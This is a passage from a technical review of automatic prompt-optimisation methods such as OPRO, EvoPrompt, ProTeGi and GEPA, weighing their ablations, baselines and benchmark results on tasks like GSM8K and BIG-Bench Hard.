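Overfitting caused only part of the gap between training and test accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard. With PaLM 2-L, the gap averaged 8.6 points for OPRO's instructions and 3.4 points for "Let's think step by step", a fixed sentence that could not have overfitted, so the training questions must have been slightly easier. With text-bison, the averages were 8.5 and 1.4 points. The search therefore probably inflated training accuracy by about 5 to 7 points.

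Yang and colleagues argue that overfitting does little harm if it affects all instructions about equally. They also reply that test accuracy was still mostly higher than with human-written instructions. The average test accuracies above support their claim that OPRO helped. But the reply doesn't hold for individual cases such as the swapped objects, and training accuracy is still a poor guide to the size of a gain.

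A harder test is whether an instruction works on a different set of questions. Yang and colleagues took two instructions from the GSM8K runs and, keeping the target model the same in each case, tried them on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Target and instruction | MultiArith (%) | AQuA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, OPRO | 95.3 | 54.3 |
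| PaLM 2-L, best baseline | 87.5 | 48.4 |
| text-bison, OPRO | 96.8 | 37.8 |
| text-bison, best baseline | 93.7 | 33.5 |

OPRO's instructions scored higher in all four comparisons, even though the table uses the best baseline for each one. The PaLM 2-L result on MultiArith is the strongest. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so its gains of 5.9 and 4.3 points are less than two standard errors. Oddly, the text-bison instruction beat the baselines on both new datasets, even though its score of 64.4% on GSM8K was below the best baseline there.

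These results make it unlikely that the instructions work only on a few hundred GSM8K questions. They don't show that an instruction written for one model works on another, or that it would help with tasks other than arithmetic and algebra.

### OPRO on newer models

PaLM 2-L and text-bison date from 2023, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks have become too easy to leave much room for better prompts. For an experiment with GPT-4.1, *GFlowPO* (2026) selected six tasks on which the model was not already close to perfect. Its optimiser, which uses a different method from OPRO, raised the average score from 71.2% to 77.5%, so even a strong model could still benefit from better prompts.

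Several groups have run OPRO on newer models, usually as a baseline for their own methods. The table gives test accuracy in per cent before and after OPRO.

| Task | Target model | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 44.3 | 51.9 | *CAPO* |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 32B | 33.1 | 46.3 | *CAPO* |
| GSM8K | Mistral Small 24B | 33.7 | 43.5 | *CAPO* |
| Subj: is a sentence subjective? | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0 | 71.3 | *CAPO* |
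| SST-5: how positive is a review? | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5 | 60.9 | *CAPO* |
| COPA: cause and effect | Llama 3.3 70B | 97.7 | 98.1 | *CAPO* |

In these experiments each model optimised its own instructions, with three runs per setting. The final instruction was chosen using a development set and tested on 500 separate questions, which avoids the selection problem in the original GSM8K table.

The gains on GSM8K look large, but the starting scores are suspiciously low for these models. The prompts asked for the answer between special markers, and part of the gain may have come from getting the model to use them properly. The starting scores also had standard deviations of 5 to 8 points, so picking the best starting instruction alone might have achieved much of the improvement.

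Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025), in *promptolution*, got a less favourable result for OPRO on GSM8K. They used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as both optimiser and target, with a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OPRO's instruction scored 69.7%, below the 78.1% average of three unoptimised prompts, while EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates earlier prompts, reached 91.0%. On SST-5, however, OPRO raised accuracy from 44.6% to 56.0%, nearly the best result of any method. The small token limit may explain OPRO's failure on GSM8K, although EvoPrompt did well under the same limit. In the rerun by Nian and colleagues, OPRO gained several points on GSM8K, so it can still work on this benchmark.

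The most favourable recent results come from a much stronger optimiser. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) let OPRO propose about 300 instructions for DeepSeek-V3, using DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, to write them. Average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 85.5% on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks that were still difficult for DeepSeek-V3. It rose from 64.2% to 94.6% on Subj, and from 66.2% to 86.4% on TREC, which asks what type of answer a question calls for. On MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, it rose only from 84.75% to 85.5%, or three more correct answers out of 400. Shi and colleagues tested the instructions with the highest validation scores and reported the best test result, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

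The type of task seems to explain much of this pattern. In Subj and TREC, the right label depends partly on the conventions of the people who made the dataset, which an optimiser can infer from examples and write down. On MedQA, a better instruction can't supply missing medical knowledge, and on COPA there is almost no room for improvement. Results with ordinary worked examples partly support this explanation. They raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Subj from 64.2% to 85.0% and lowered it on MedQA, but added less than four points on TREC.

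Results on Subj also suggest that the optimiser's ability matters. In *CAPO*, the three models of 24 to 70 billion parameters reached 71% to 77% when they wrote their own instructions, far below the 94.6% from DeepSeek-R1. But the target models, budgets and starting prompts also differed, so this comparison can't separate the optimiser's effect from the target model's.

Using a strong model as the optimiser does not always improve scores. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six prompt optimisation methods on eight models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash writing the prompts. The largest gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and four of the eight models showed no significant gain. GPT-4o mini scored 5.84% without optimisation and 5.90% with the best method, although Gemini 3.5 Flash itself scored 55.4% on the same benchmark.

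## Experiments that change what the optimiser is shown

Scores can rise during an OPRO run even if the optimiser model doesn't use the trajectory, because the program keeps the best of many attempts. To test whether the optimiser learns from the trajectory, researchers change what the meta-prompt contains. They also remove the trajectory and have the model write roughly the same number of instructions without it.

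### OPRO's ablations

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system and keeps the rest. Yang and colleagues ran their ablations on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench Hard task that involves judging whether statements about sport are plausible, with three runs per setting. PaLM 2-L wrote the instructions for text-bison, the target model.

| What changed | Settings | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Order of past instructions | Lowest score first, highest first, random | Lowest first |
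| Scores | Whole numbers, 20 coarse bands, hidden | Showing them |
| Task examples | 0, 3, 10 | 3; ten gave no clear benefit |
| Instructions per step | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 |
| Temperature | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.0 |

OPRO's default settings did well in every comparison, perhaps because Yang and colleagues had chosen them using similar tasks. They published most of these results as curves, so the sizes of the differences are hard to judge.

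The effect of order is slight evidence against the idea that the optimiser compares scores, because an instruction's place in the list would not affect a model that compared scores carefully. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model imitates whatever is near the end of its prompt, where the default order puts the best instruction so far. Newer models seem less dependent on position. In the numerical tests by Redko and colleagues, the next proposal was always closest to the best earlier point, not to the most recent one.

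Hiding the scores made the results worse, but it removed only part of the information, because the list still contained only the best instructions, in ascending order of score. A more direct test would attach the scores to the wrong instructions, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

Varying the number of instructions generated per step gives better evidence that the optimiser uses the trajectory. The total number of instructions was the same in every setting, so batch size should have made no difference if the optimiser had ignored the trajectory. Sixteen per step did worse than eight, which is expected if the optimiser benefits from seeing new scores often. But one or two per step also did worse than eight, although these settings update the trajectory most often. Yang and colleagues attribute this to instability.

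At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the optimiser often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0, it more often ignored the trajectory, and accuracy did not rise steadily. This fits the view that the trajectory matters, although high temperatures also make the text less coherent.

The loop doesn't always recover from a poor start. When PaLM 2-L was the target, runs that began with "Let's think step by step" kept scoring higher than those that began with an empty instruction or "Let's solve the problem". The starting point made little difference when text-bison was the target.

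### Fifty instructions at once

Yang and colleagues also tested the loop as a whole. They had instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L write 50 instructions from a meta-prompt that contained only the seed instruction with its score, the task examples and the usual directions. On GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L as the target, none of the 50 beat the seed, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 64.4% in training and 60.8% on the test. The loop had found "Let's do the math!" by its fifth step, after at most 40 instructions. That instruction scored 78.2% in training and 76.3% on the test. (Elsewhere in the same paper, it appears at step 6.)

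The result on the sport task was much closer. The best of the 50 scored 84.0% in training and 80.0% on the test, against 88.0% and 84.5% for the loop's instruction from step 4. The gap is two answers out of 50 in training and nine out of 200 on the test, which could be chance.

On GSM8K, chance is a less likely explanation. Suppose the loop's 40 instructions had really come from the same distribution as the other 50. The published run lists four instructions that beat the seed within those first steps. If the order of all 90 were random, the probability that all four fell among the loop's 40 would be

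(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (90 × 89 × 88 × 87) ≈ 0.04

The true figure is probably lower, because the list shows only some of the instructions in the run. So the control makes it unlikely that the early gains on GSM8K came from repeated sampling of the original meta-prompt.

This result doesn't show that the optimiser learned from the pattern of past scores. After the first step, the meta-prompt contained better instructions as well as more of them. A model that only wrote variations on the last instruction in the list would also have moved away from the seed. Ruling this out would require a loop that showed the optimiser only the best instruction so far.

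The 50 instructions were also a weak sample. All of them came from a prompt built around one mediocre seed, and none did as well as the already known "Let's think step by step". A method that asked for more varied instructions might have found something similar without any loop. It is also hard to judge a full run of 1,600 instructions from only 50.

### Random sampling with the same budget

*Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave OPRO and random sampling equal budgets to find a good separator, the text between an input and its answer, such as "Answer:". OPRO ran for up to 40 steps with four proposals each, and the random methods produced 160 candidates. Each model wrote and tested its own separators on nine text classification tasks, using 64 training examples per task.

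The table shows average test accuracy in per cent. "Examples only" means the model was given three task examples but no past separators. "Examples and record" adds the past separators with their scores. Full OPRO also includes the written directions.

| Model | "Answer:" | Random tokens | Examples only | Examples and record | Full OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8B | 50.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
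| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 50.3 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 65.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

Comparing "Examples only" with "Examples and record" nearly isolates the effect of the trajectory. The record added an average of 0.3 points across these six models. The written directions worsened results for all six.

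OPRO raised GPT-2 Large's score by 11.5 points, but tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary did slightly better. A model of that age and size could also hardly have understood the meta-prompt. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from selection, so an improvement over the seed prompt is not evidence that a small model can use past scores.

Some of the winning separators were meaningless. On a task that involves sorting news articles by topic, the best separator from "Examples and record" with Llama 2 7B was "00:57". It tied in training with OPRO's "The new text is the following:" and with a string of random tokens.

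Two of the random methods also beat OPRO on GPT-3.5, so model size is not the whole explanation. The task probably matters too. In these experiments the prompt already contained one solved example, and the separator mainly had to steer the model towards the right label, which left little for an intelligent optimiser to work out. Lu and colleagues also tried random strings on GSM8K but did not run OPRO there, so their results don't conflict with the one-step control.

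Work on program search also suggests that the value of a loop depends on the task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to compare independent sampling from the task description with three loops that repeatedly edit earlier programs. One edit used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, because the prompt contained earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens, the loops beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, a geometry puzzle in which small edits to a good program keep improving the result. All these margins are lower bounds, since the loops were still improving when the comparison ended.

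The cost argument applies less to OPRO, where most of the calls go to the target model, so counting instructions is a reasonably fair way to compare methods.

### Two parents or twenty past instructions

EvoPrompt gives its optimiser much less history than OPRO does. In the genetic version, the optimiser combines two existing prompts and alters the result. A second version, based on differential evolution, first has the optimiser identify where two prompts differ. Neither version shows the optimiser the prompts' scores.

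Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with both versions of EvoPrompt, using gpt-3.5-turbo as the optimiser. On GSM8K, all runs started from "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer." OPRO's prompts improved steadily, while both versions of EvoPrompt made the prompts worse. On the sport task, where the starting prompts named the subject, the differential evolution version of EvoPrompt found better prompts, but its progress was less stable than OPRO's.

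This result can't be credited to the longer record alone, because EvoPrompt's optimiser also saw no task examples. A model can't tell from "Here is the answer." that the task is arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues give this as the main reason EvoPrompt failed on GSM8K. The temperatures also differed, at 1.0 for OPRO and 0.5 for EvoPrompt. A fair test of the longer record would have given both methods the same examples.

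Other comparisons have favoured EvoPrompt. *promptolution* found it far ahead of OPRO on GSM8K with Gemma 3, and *EvoPrompt* (2023) reports consistent gains over existing methods on 31 datasets. But EvoPrompt doesn't always beat plain sampling by much. Lu and colleagues found that its two versions averaged 75.9% and 77.1% on seven classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for sampling with task examples.

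### The analogy with gradient descent

Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, varied the amount and kind of history more systematically. They took their ideas from gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Each step changes the weights Θ by

Θₖ₊₁ = Θₖ − τₖgₖ

where g is the gradient and the learning rate τ sets the size of the step. Many versions add momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running total:

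vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + gₖ

With β below 1, older gradients gradually lose influence. Momentum stops one misleading gradient from sending the search in the wrong direction.

In the GPO method, the current instruction and its score correspond to the gradient, past instructions correspond to momentum, and a limit on how many words the optimiser may change corresponds to the learning rate. This is only an analogy, since GPO doesn't compute a direction and the word limit is a sentence in the meta-prompt.

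They tested each component on four BIG-Bench Hard tasks with three pairs of models and averaged three runs. The table below gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column shows the results of combining similar past instructions with a word limit that shrinks during the run.

| Optimiser and target | Empty instruction | Current instruction only | With best past instructions | With similar past instructions | With similar ones and word limit |
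|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.3 | 41.1 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4, Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.3 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | 60.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 67.8 |

Without any history, a loop that showed the optimiser only the current instruction and its score achieved 76% to 86% of the gain achieved with the most useful history. Including the highest-scoring past instructions, as OPRO does for its trajectory, added 0.5 to 1.4 points. Including past instructions similar in meaning to the current one added 1.1 to 2.6 points. Summaries of the history made almost no difference.

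The shrinking word limit added 1.1 to 1.8 points over rewriting without a limit. Asking for a new instruction usually worked slightly better than asking for an edit of the old one. Written reflection on errors lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons, though later work on written feedback complicates this result.

Warm-up, another standard part of neural network training, starts with small steps and enlarges them over the first 5% of the run. In GPO it lowered accuracy in every setting, in one case by 3 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that early exploration is important. But it would be surprising if restricting so few steps lowered accuracy that much, so some of these differences may be noise between runs. If so, the benefit of history is uncertain too, although history helped for all three pairs of models.

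Other studies disagree about how much history to show. *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025) found that a running record of the best prompts made optimisation more stable and stopped the optimiser from reintroducing bad ideas. In *LabBook* (2026), a study of program search, putting every past program in the prompt more than doubled the cost without improving the overall result.

### Inheritance from the best prompt so far

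If most of the gain comes from rewriting the current best instruction, that instruction may be the optimiser's main memory. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested this in 1,750 runs on nine tasks, with ten runs per setting. Their optimiser revised either the original seed every time or the best candidate so far, which they call the parent. The optimiser also saw some of the target model's mistakes with the correct answers, and they separately varied which mistakes it saw.

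Each search allowed only 7 new prompts, or 11 new programs on the two coding tasks. GPT-4.1 mini was both optimiser and target. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on held-out questions across the seven main tasks.

| What the optimiser saw | Revising the seed | Revising the parent |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 51.5 | – |
| The first four mistakes | 63.3 | 94.6 |
| Four varied mistakes | 69.4 | 94.0 |
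| Four random examples, right or wrong | 68.6 | 88.6 |
| A summary of all mistakes, with correct answers | 78.9 | 92.8 |

Revising the parent prompt when the optimiser saw only four mistakes scored 15.7 points higher than revising the seed prompt when it saw a summary of all the mistakes. In runs that revised the parent, the summary gave a 17-point lead after two rounds on the five tasks with the most room for improvement, but that lead had disappeared by the fourth round.

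Inheritance helps in two ways here. The new prompt keeps the rules found in earlier rounds, and solved cases drop off the list of mistakes, so the optimiser is shown new mistakes. On those five tasks, the optimiser was shown the same 17% to 25% of the search examples each time in runs that kept returning to the seed, compared with 46% to 86% over the whole search in parent runs. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

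A stronger optimiser did not make up for a lack of inheritance. On three tasks, Yang and Shi replaced GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 as the optimiser and kept the target the same. Average accuracy changed by between −6.9 and +0.2 points, depending on the setting, while inheritance with GPT-4.1 still added 38 points.

These experiments don't show that a trajectory like OPRO's is useful, because the optimiser never saw a list of past instructions and no run tested inheritance with scores alone. The tasks also favoured gradual accumulation, because most of the seeds left out facts that the optimiser could learn only from mistakes. In one task, the target had to name the type of a value, and the grader accepted only exact labels such as "hex_color". The optimiser saw four mistakes per round, so it could not learn all 12 labels in one round.

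Inheritance made no difference when the optimiser could already write a good prompt from prior knowledge. On a task that involved rewriting dates in a standard format, the seed scored 75%, and the optimiser reached 100% without any feedback. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, that optimisers tend to rely on prior knowledge even when given the target's errors. Prior knowledge is thus a third explanation for a good result, besides learning from the record and lucky sampling.

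On two public benchmarks, inheritance added 15.8 points for classifying bank customers' questions and 1.7 points for identifying translation errors. The banking runs often failed because the optimiser saw the correct labels but didn't write them into the prompt. Adding an instruction to copy such facts raised the accuracy of parent runs from 37.2% to 85.6%. On the translation task, where the seed already listed every option, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2%.

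## Scores compared with written criticism

Scores can be used to rank instructions, but they don't show what went wrong. Suppose two instructions both score 70% on GSM8K, but the target model mishandles percentages with one and reasons well but answers in the wrong units with the other. OPRO's trajectory would list the same number for both, although they need different repairs. Accuracy on 261 questions can take only 262 values, so a score carries at most about 8 bits of information (log₂ 262), far less than one sentence of criticism.

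*Feedback Descent* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for this. A search that uses only scores slows down exponentially as the number of things that could be changed grows. Feedback that points in the right direction avoids this slowdown. But the proof assumes that the feedback is good, and much of the disagreement in this field is about whether it is.

In OPRO, Yang and colleagues tried replacing the random task examples in the meta-prompt with questions the target model had got wrong, but the results were about the same. They concluded that the optimiser could not work out from the errors alone why the answers were wrong, and suggested giving it richer feedback. Methods based on written feedback add a step in which a model states the likely cause of the errors before rewriting the instruction.

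### ProTeGi

ProTeGi keeps up to four prompts at a time. In each step, it does the following for each one:

1. The target model answers 64 training questions, and the program collects the mistakes.
2. For each group of four mistakes, the optimiser model gives four reasons why the prompt might have caused them.
3. The optimiser rewrites the prompt once for each reason, with the mistakes in view.
4. The optimiser paraphrases each new prompt twice.
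5. The program picks eight of the resulting prompts at random to be scored.

Sixteen mistakes would lead to 16 criticisms, 16 rewritten prompts and 32 paraphrases. The program then keeps the best four prompts overall and starts again from those. Keeping several candidates is called beam search, and it lets the program continue with other prompts if a promising one stops improving.

To save money, the program does not test every candidate equally. One of its rules tests whichever prompt p has the highest value of

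Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of questions already spent on it, t counts the rounds of testing, and c sets how much to favour prompts with few tests. Strong prompts and neglected ones therefore get most of the questions.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech, false political statements, Arabic sarcasm, and attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules. Engineers wrote the seed instructions in one quick pass. With gpt-3.5-turbo, ProTeGi improved on the seeds' F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, by an average of 15.3%. It scored 3.9% higher than repeated paraphrasing, which used the same number of candidates but no criticism. So paraphrasing and selection alone would have produced about three quarters of the improvement.

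A repeat with 12 runs per method gave similar results. ProTeGi was 5 points more accurate than paraphrasing on chatbot attacks, 2 points on false statements, and 1 point on the other two tasks. Choosing carefully which prompts to test mattered at least as much. With an average of 25 tests per prompt, the rule above raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.83 on chatbot attacks and from 0.59 to 0.66 on false statements, compared with testing all prompts equally.

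Some of the criticism was plainly wrong. In one example, a user asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project", and the target model failed to flag this as an attack. The optimiser criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on attacks, and changed the task to detecting whether a message was about child grooming. In another case, the optimiser did not use its own criticism and instead redefined hate speech from general knowledge. Selection can discard such prompts, but only after testing them. Test scores on all four tasks peaked after about three steps.

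On chatbot attacks, F1 varied widely with the model, from 0.55 with the original GPT-3 to 0.75 with InstructGPT, 0.85 with gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.88 with GPT-4. The comparison does not separate the effect of the model that optimised the prompt from the effect of the model that used it.

*TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems of several model calls, passing written feedback backwards from the final output to each earlier call.

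### GEPA

GEPA also works on systems with several prompts, called modules. For example, a system might search for documents, summarise them, search again and then answer. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that changes one module at a time:

```
pool ← { the system with its seed prompts }

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent ← a system drawn from pool (see below)
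    module ← the next prompt in line for a change
    run parent on a few training questions
    new ← parent, with module rewritten in light of
          the traces, scores and feedback
    run new on the same questions
    if its average score is higher:
        add new to pool
        score new on the whole selection set

return the system with the best average on the selection set
```

A trace is the text a run produces, including the model's reasoning and tool use. The feedback can also include text from the grader. If a program fails to compile, for example, GEPA shows the optimiser the compiler's error message as well as the score of 0.

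GEPA chooses parents from the Pareto front. A candidate is left out of this set if another does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Suppose prompt A answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, B answers only question 4, and C answers questions 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A answers the same two questions and also question 3. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of questions on which each is best. A search that always started from the top scorer would never build on B, the only prompt that answers question 4 correctly.

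The resulting prompts are long and specific. In a system for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the seed prompt for the second search was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary. GEPA's version explains that the query should find what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

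The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. MIPROv2 uses scores to search for a combination of instructions and worked examples. The table gives test scores, and its last column gives GEPA's budget in rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one question.

| Task | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
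|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
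| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, about six times GEPA's average. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts, and it learned from only 79 to 737 training rollouts before reaching its best result.

GRPO scored higher on AIME, but its six-point lead is about two of the 30 problems. The comparison may also be unfair to GRPO, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects train with up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The results show that GEPA learns faster from few rollouts, but they are weaker evidence about which method would do better with many.

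With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for MIPROv2. This lead can't be attributed to written feedback alone, because the methods also search differently. On four of the tasks with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues kept the reflection step and changed only how GEPA chose parent prompts. The Pareto rule gained 12.4 points over the seed prompt, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt so far and 5.1 for beam search. About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depended on how it chose parents.

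Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, raised its own average score by 9.6 points using prompts it wrote itself. The same prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points that GPT-4.1 mini gained from writing its own. Half of the 9.0-point gain came from HotpotQA, so the benefit is less general than the average suggests. Still, the results strongly suggest that small models can write useful prompts.

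### Whether the criticism finds the cause

Ma and colleagues made the best-known case against reflection. They compared five methods that used the same starting prompts and search, and differed only in how they wrote new prompts. GPT-4 optimised prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The four tasks came from BIG-Bench and included counting objects, following directions and recognising sarcasm.

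Paraphrasing the prompt without feedback did about as well as written criticism on many tasks. More elaborate criticism did not notably improve on ProTeGi's. OPRO did worse than the other methods on most tasks, but it ran for at most ten steps here instead of its usual 200.

Ma and colleagues then flipped the answers of the target model, Llama 2, so that the optimiser, GPT-4, explained mistakes that Llama 2 had not made. On three of the four tasks, the final prompts were about as good as with real errors. On object counting, they were slightly worse, but the best test scores were still close.

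The criticism hardly changed either. On object counting, a common complaint was that the model might fail to count "a" or "an" as one. This made up 20% of the criticism for Llama 2's real errors, 12% for the false errors, and 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors. The optimiser, GPT-4, sometimes repeated the complaint when the prompt already dealt with it. It seems to have been guessing what usually goes wrong in counting tasks.

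These tests do not show how often the optimiser misread the cause of an error, because nobody knew the true causes. The closest measure is how often it repeated a criticism. From the second step onwards, more than half of the criticisms of a prompt raised an issue that earlier criticism of that prompt had covered. The diagnosis may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the rewritten prompt failed to fix the problem.

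Ma and colleagues took ProTeGi's prompts after one or two steps and searched for better wordings of them. On most tasks, the new prompts beat both ProTeGi's own best prompts and paraphrases of the original prompts. This suggests that the criticism had added something useful, but that its first wording often didn't suit the target model.

The target models were also poor at following new instructions, so even a correct diagnosis of a prompt's faults would often have been of little use. When Ma and colleagues added a simple request, such as including the word "Alright" in the answer, Llama 2 followed it less than half the time at most steps, and less often as the prompts developed. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed it less than 30% of the time at most steps.

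Ma and colleagues therefore proposed optimising the target's behaviour directly. In their method, Automatic Behavior Optimization, the optimiser writes a step-by-step procedure with a worked example of how to follow it. When the target makes a mistake, the optimiser looks for the step that failed and breaks it into smaller ones. For example, Llama 2 was bad at adding lists of numbers, so the revised procedure made it add them one at a time.

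The table gives Llama 2's accuracy in per cent. The second column is for the best prompt found with ProTeGi and its variants, the third is for the new method after two steps, and the last is for the new method's best prompts without the demonstration.

| Task | ProTeGi and variants | New method | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 45.5 | 88.5 | 38.5 |
| Following directions | 66.0 | 89.0 | 62.5 |
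| Sarcasm | 73.6 | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| Question selection | 72.5 | 81.0 | 68.0 |

The initial prompts also included a demonstration, but the score on object counting was only 48.5% with them, so the procedure and the demonstration were both needed. This suggests that a weak target model may need to be shown how to apply even a good instruction.

### Later comparisons

Newer optimisers are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but Ma and colleagues' strangest result has held up. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback based on the correct answers with feedback based on deliberately wrong ones, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. The wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy on any of the three datasets.

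With 30 runs per setting, the main tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed smaller harm. The tests that added a selection step had only five runs and a 12% chance of detecting a large effect, so they provide very little evidence.

Feedback still helped on the arithmetic and the logic puzzles, where it beat simply asking the model to improve the prompt, though for the puzzles this held only without the selection step. On the science questions, that request alone already beat the seed. Melcer and colleagues think that the optimiser mostly learns about the general form of the task, such as working step by step, not concluding "unknown", or keeping answers short enough to avoid being cut off. It can learn this from the target's outputs even when the answer key is wrong.

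Other comparisons show a clearer benefit from feedback. *ESPO* (2026) started every method from a deliberately bad prompt, which in one case told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. The average score over seven datasets was 31.1% with the bad prompts, 50.9% with COPRO, which does not reflect on errors, and 70.9% with GEPA, which does. ESPO's own method, which also reflects on errors, reached 74.7%. Written criticism works well on a faulty starting prompt because the same sentence causes all the mistakes. The gap would probably be smaller with a reasonable starting prompt.

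*MoMHa* (2026) used the same optimiser throughout and varied only the feedback it received, on an artificial text classification task. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full traces. According to the paper, summaries probably did worse because they hid which of several model calls had failed. This is one small experiment that reports the best result found during each search, but it suggests that written criticism can be worse than none if it replaces the details of what happened.

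### Repairs that cause new errors

A prompt applies to every question, so an edit that fixes one mistake can cause others. In one example from *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), repeated corrections first raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%. After 12 steps, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

STEVE, which builds on TextGrad, bases its criticism only on questions the target got wrong. It then tests each new prompt on four of those hard questions and on 20 questions that the seed prompt had answered correctly. The score of a candidate is

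improvement − λ × max(0, regression)

where improvement is the gain in accuracy on the hard questions and regression is the loss on the others. STEVE rejects candidates that score zero or less. The weight λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step. At the start, a prompt that fixes one hard question can therefore lose three of the 20 others and still pass, because 1.5 × 0.15 is less than 0.25. By the twelfth step it can lose only one.

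Xu and colleagues tested STEVE and TextGrad on ten benchmarks with gpt-3.5-turbo as the target and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 as the optimiser. STEVE's final prompt never scored lower than the starting prompt, but TextGrad's did in 5 of the 30 combinations, once by 7.2 points with GPT-5 as the optimiser.

The ablations used GPT-4o as the optimiser, and the table gives accuracy in per cent.

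| Source of criticism | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| All answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Wrong answers, no regression check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Wrong answers, with regression check | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Criticism of correct answers was useless or slightly harmful, which seems to conflict with the finding that false errors do no harm. An optimiser may write sensible general advice for the task when it treats an answer as wrong, but make arbitrary changes when it treats the answer as correct, because it has nothing to fix. None of these studies tests that explanation.

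Successes may still be useful for comparison. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) gives the optimiser both failures and similar questions that the target answered correctly, to show it what to preserve. One repair raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 51.4% to 60.4%. *AdaGEPA* (2026) also finds that the choice of examples matters, but that picking them for difficulty or variety does not reliably produce broader improvements.

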